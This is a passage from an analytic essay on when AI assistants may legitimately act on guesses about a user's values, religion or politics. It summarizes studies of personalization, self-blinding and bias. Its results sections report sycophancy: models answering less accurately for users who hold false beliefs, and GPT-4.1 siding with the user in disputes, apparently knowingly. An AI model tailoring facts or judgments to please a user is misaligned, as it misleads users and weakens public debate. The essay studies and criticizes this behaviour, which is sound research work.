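The calculation includes only gains and losses to the user. Suppose an assistant softens the case for abortion rights when it takes a user for an opponent of abortion, and it is right 70% of the time. If opponents gain 2 points of satisfaction from the softened answer and the others lose 1, the average gain is 1.1 points, so the guess counts as an improvement. The calculation omits the effect on public debate when people hear weaker versions of the arguments they reject.

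An experiment by Jin and colleagues shows that this can also affect factual accuracy. They told language models that a user held a true or false belief, such as that the earth is round or flat, then asked a question from a collection about misinformation, such as whether vaccination causes autism. GPT-4 answered correctly about 89% of the time for users with a true belief, and about seven percentage points less often for users with a false one. The models are old, but the problem is general, because a user who believes one false claim may like an answer that supports another.

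The calculation also omits wrongs that leave the user no worse off, such as when an assistant violates a user's privacy by making a guess that turns out to be useful. One could add a penalty for such wrongs to the formula, but its size would depend on the answer to the moral question the formula was supposed to help answer.

An average doesn't show how gains and losses are distributed. If a million people had names like the saver's, guessing would produce a total gain of 3.1 million, but 540,000 people would gain 10 each and 460,000 would lose 5 each, and the same people would lose every time. A gain for one user doesn't compensate another, which is why Cen and Raghavan don't accept good average performance as a sufficient defense.

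Answering one question is a small burden, but a user who had to answer ten a day would probably start ignoring them. The assistant can save an answer to avoid asking again, but then it keeps a record of something sensitive. The burden also varies between people. Someone who avoids mentioning their religion may find a question about it much more unpleasant than an irrelevant line of advice.

### Asking about values

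In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Belinda Li and colleagues tested asking people what they wanted as an alternative to guessing. They had language models interview people on tasks that included moral reasoning. The answers were often more informative than instructions or labeled examples that people wrote themselves, and people felt the interviews took less effort.

An assistant can also start from a standard questionnaire. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used one with 57 items that measures how important each of 19 values, such as security, achievement and tolerance, is to a person. From 959 Americans who had completed it, they chose 152 with very different value profiles. They paired these profiles with requests drawn from a set of 1,501 invented requests for advice, each involving a conflict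 between two values. In a sample of real chatbot conversations, 25% of the requests for personal advice contained such a conflict.

Their method selects the values that matter for each request. A language model first rates how relevant each value is, as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the system then calculates:

priority = importance to the user × relevance to the request

The system measures importance relative to the user's own average, so a value the user cares about less than average gets a negative score. Suppose someone scores 1.5 on tradition and 1.2 on security and asks whether to leave a safe job. If tradition has a relevance of 0 and security has a relevance of 1, the system leaves tradition out even though the user cares about it more. It identifies for the model the two highest-priority values and the relevant values the user considers less important.

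Another model then rated how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared the ranking of values in the answer with the ranking in the user's profile, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, scored 0.131 without any information about the user. Adding the user's age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation raised its score only to 0.133. It scored 0.292 with the full profile and 0.372 with only the selected values. Additional training on individual values raised the score to 0.522.

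Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed the same pattern, with 0.064 for no information, 0.067 for demographics, 0.214 for the full profile and 0.354 for the selected values. Demographics made almost no difference even though they included political affiliation. However, the researchers deliberately chose people with distinctive profiles, and group averages probably fit these people worse than they fit most.

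The improvement was also less obvious to human readers. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the selected values at 4.44 in the ordinary answers and 4.62 in the personalized ones. The experiment did not test whether answers that matched users' profiles gave them better advice. An answer that matches someone's values can also be more persuasive, so Poole and Jahanbakhsh want companies to tell users when an answer is tailored in this way. They also think companies should use a profile only if the user has consented and can withdraw that consent.

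Since the selected values worked better than the full profile, one relevant question may be more useful than a long questionnaire. Hwang and colleagues similarly found that three closely related opinions were almost as informative as eight. In the savings case, the assistant would learn more of what it needs by asking "Do you want to avoid accounts that pay interest?" than by asking 57 questions about the saver's general values.

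### Letting users correct the guess

An assistant can also make a guess, show it to the user and let them change it. This takes less effort than a questionnaire. But a list of guesses that users have to look for is a weak safeguard, as Facebook's little-known page of ad categories showed. It is better to mention the guess in the answer it affects, for example, "I've left out pork because you avoided it last month."

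Letting people see what a company has inferred about them does little good if the company can ignore their corrections. Wachter and Mittelstadt distinguish verifiable inferences, such as "Jessie is a homeowner", from unverifiable ones, such as "Jade will default on a loan in the next five years". They expect companies to correct a verifiable inference when someone proves it wrong. People could also object to an unverifiable inference and supply more information, but the company would not have to change it.

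A guess about someone's values doesn't fit neatly into either category. No document can prove that a user objects to interest, but users usually know their own values better than the company does. A lender may have reason to doubt what Jade says about her future payments because she wants the loan. An assistant helping someone choose a savings account has much less reason to doubt what they say they want. People can misjudge their own values, which is a reason to discuss the guess with the user but not to keep acting on it after they reject it.

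### Answering without the cue

When a user's identity should make no difference, as in the abortion case, the assistant needs to answer as if it had no information about the user's location or politics, rather than make a better guess. Christian and Mazor (2026) found in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* that the obvious method, telling the model to ignore such information, can make things worse.

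They gave two models 65 descriptions of a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Varying the person's gender and race produced 520 versions. They compared each answer with the model's answer when the description mentioned neither. The table shows the average difference in log odds. A difference of 1.34 could move the probability of "yes" from 50% to 79%.

| What the model was told | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
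|---|---|---|
| Nothing about bias | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| To ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| To answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, but they moved individual answers further from the ones the models gave when the information was actually missing. Models, like people, seem to be bad at working out what they would have decided without information they were given.

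Unlike a person, a model can find out how it would have answered without information about someone's race or gender. Christian and Mazor let models send a description to a fresh copy of themselves that had not seen the rest of the conversation. When the models received an answer from a copy that had no information about race or gender, they nearly always adopted it, and the researchers found no significant bias for or against any group.

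The method worked less well for flattery. In 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about cleaning, both models tended to side with whichever party was the user. When GPT-4.1 was told not to flatter the user, it became biased towards the other party. When it saw the decision of a copy that didn't know which party was the user, it followed decisions that favored the user 83% of the time and those that didn't 76% of the time. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models sometimes favored the user knowingly.

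These results may not carry over fully to guesses about values. The race and gender in the tests belonged to the person described, not the user, and the tests did not cover religion or politics. Someone also has to remove the cues. When GPT-4.1 was told to ignore race and gender and had to write the description for the copy itself, it still revealed the person's gender through pronouns in a third of its requests. Political cues are much harder to remove than pronouns because a user's politics can show in the wording of a whole conversation. Using a second copy also takes more time and computing power.

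Hiding the cue would not help in the other two cases. A copy not given the saver's name would list only the usual accounts, and one not given last month's recipes might suggest pork.

### Where the tests agree and conflict

Accuracy is not enough to make an inference legitimate under any of the four tests. A guess about a Texan's view on abortion could be right and still not belong in the answer, and a rule with excellent average results could still be wrong for the person it affects. Under all four tests, legitimacy also depends on how the inference is used, so a guess about the saver's religion can justify adding a line but not shortening the list.

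It also matters whether the company had an easy alternative. Cen and Raghavan suggest a complaints procedure that resembles US employment law. The complainant first shows that a company applied a rule without enough care. The company can reply that changing the decision would have taken significant resources or harmed others. The complainant can still win by proposing a method that avoids those problems. A saver who was shown only interest-free accounts could easily propose one, since the company could have listed the other accounts too.

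The tests differ in how much weight they give to custom. Nissenbaum favors established norms by default because they often reflect a settled compromise between different interests, though she allows that they may instead reflect the wishes of the powerful. Wachter and Mittelstadt deny that people's expectations can justify a practice. If users came to expect assistants to guess their religion, Nissenbaum would count that custom in favor of guessing, but Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal would still require a company to give its reasons.

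Jin and colleagues also disagree with Nissenbaum about consent. They treat it as an important part of whether a practice is acceptable, while she considers it only one of many possible conditions on sharing information and argues that privacy policies fail to give people real control. A user's agreement to a long policy before opening the assistant would therefore give Nissenbaum little reason to approve of the inference.

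The hardest conflict is over how much an assistant should find out about a user. Cen and Raghavan would generally want it to treat the saver as an individual by considering more than his name, and his old chats and emails might show whether he avoids interest. Under contextual integrity, searching them for signs of his religion could be a more serious intrusion than guessing from his name. The assistant can get individual evidence without the search by asking whether he wants to avoid interest, and he can decide how much to tell it.
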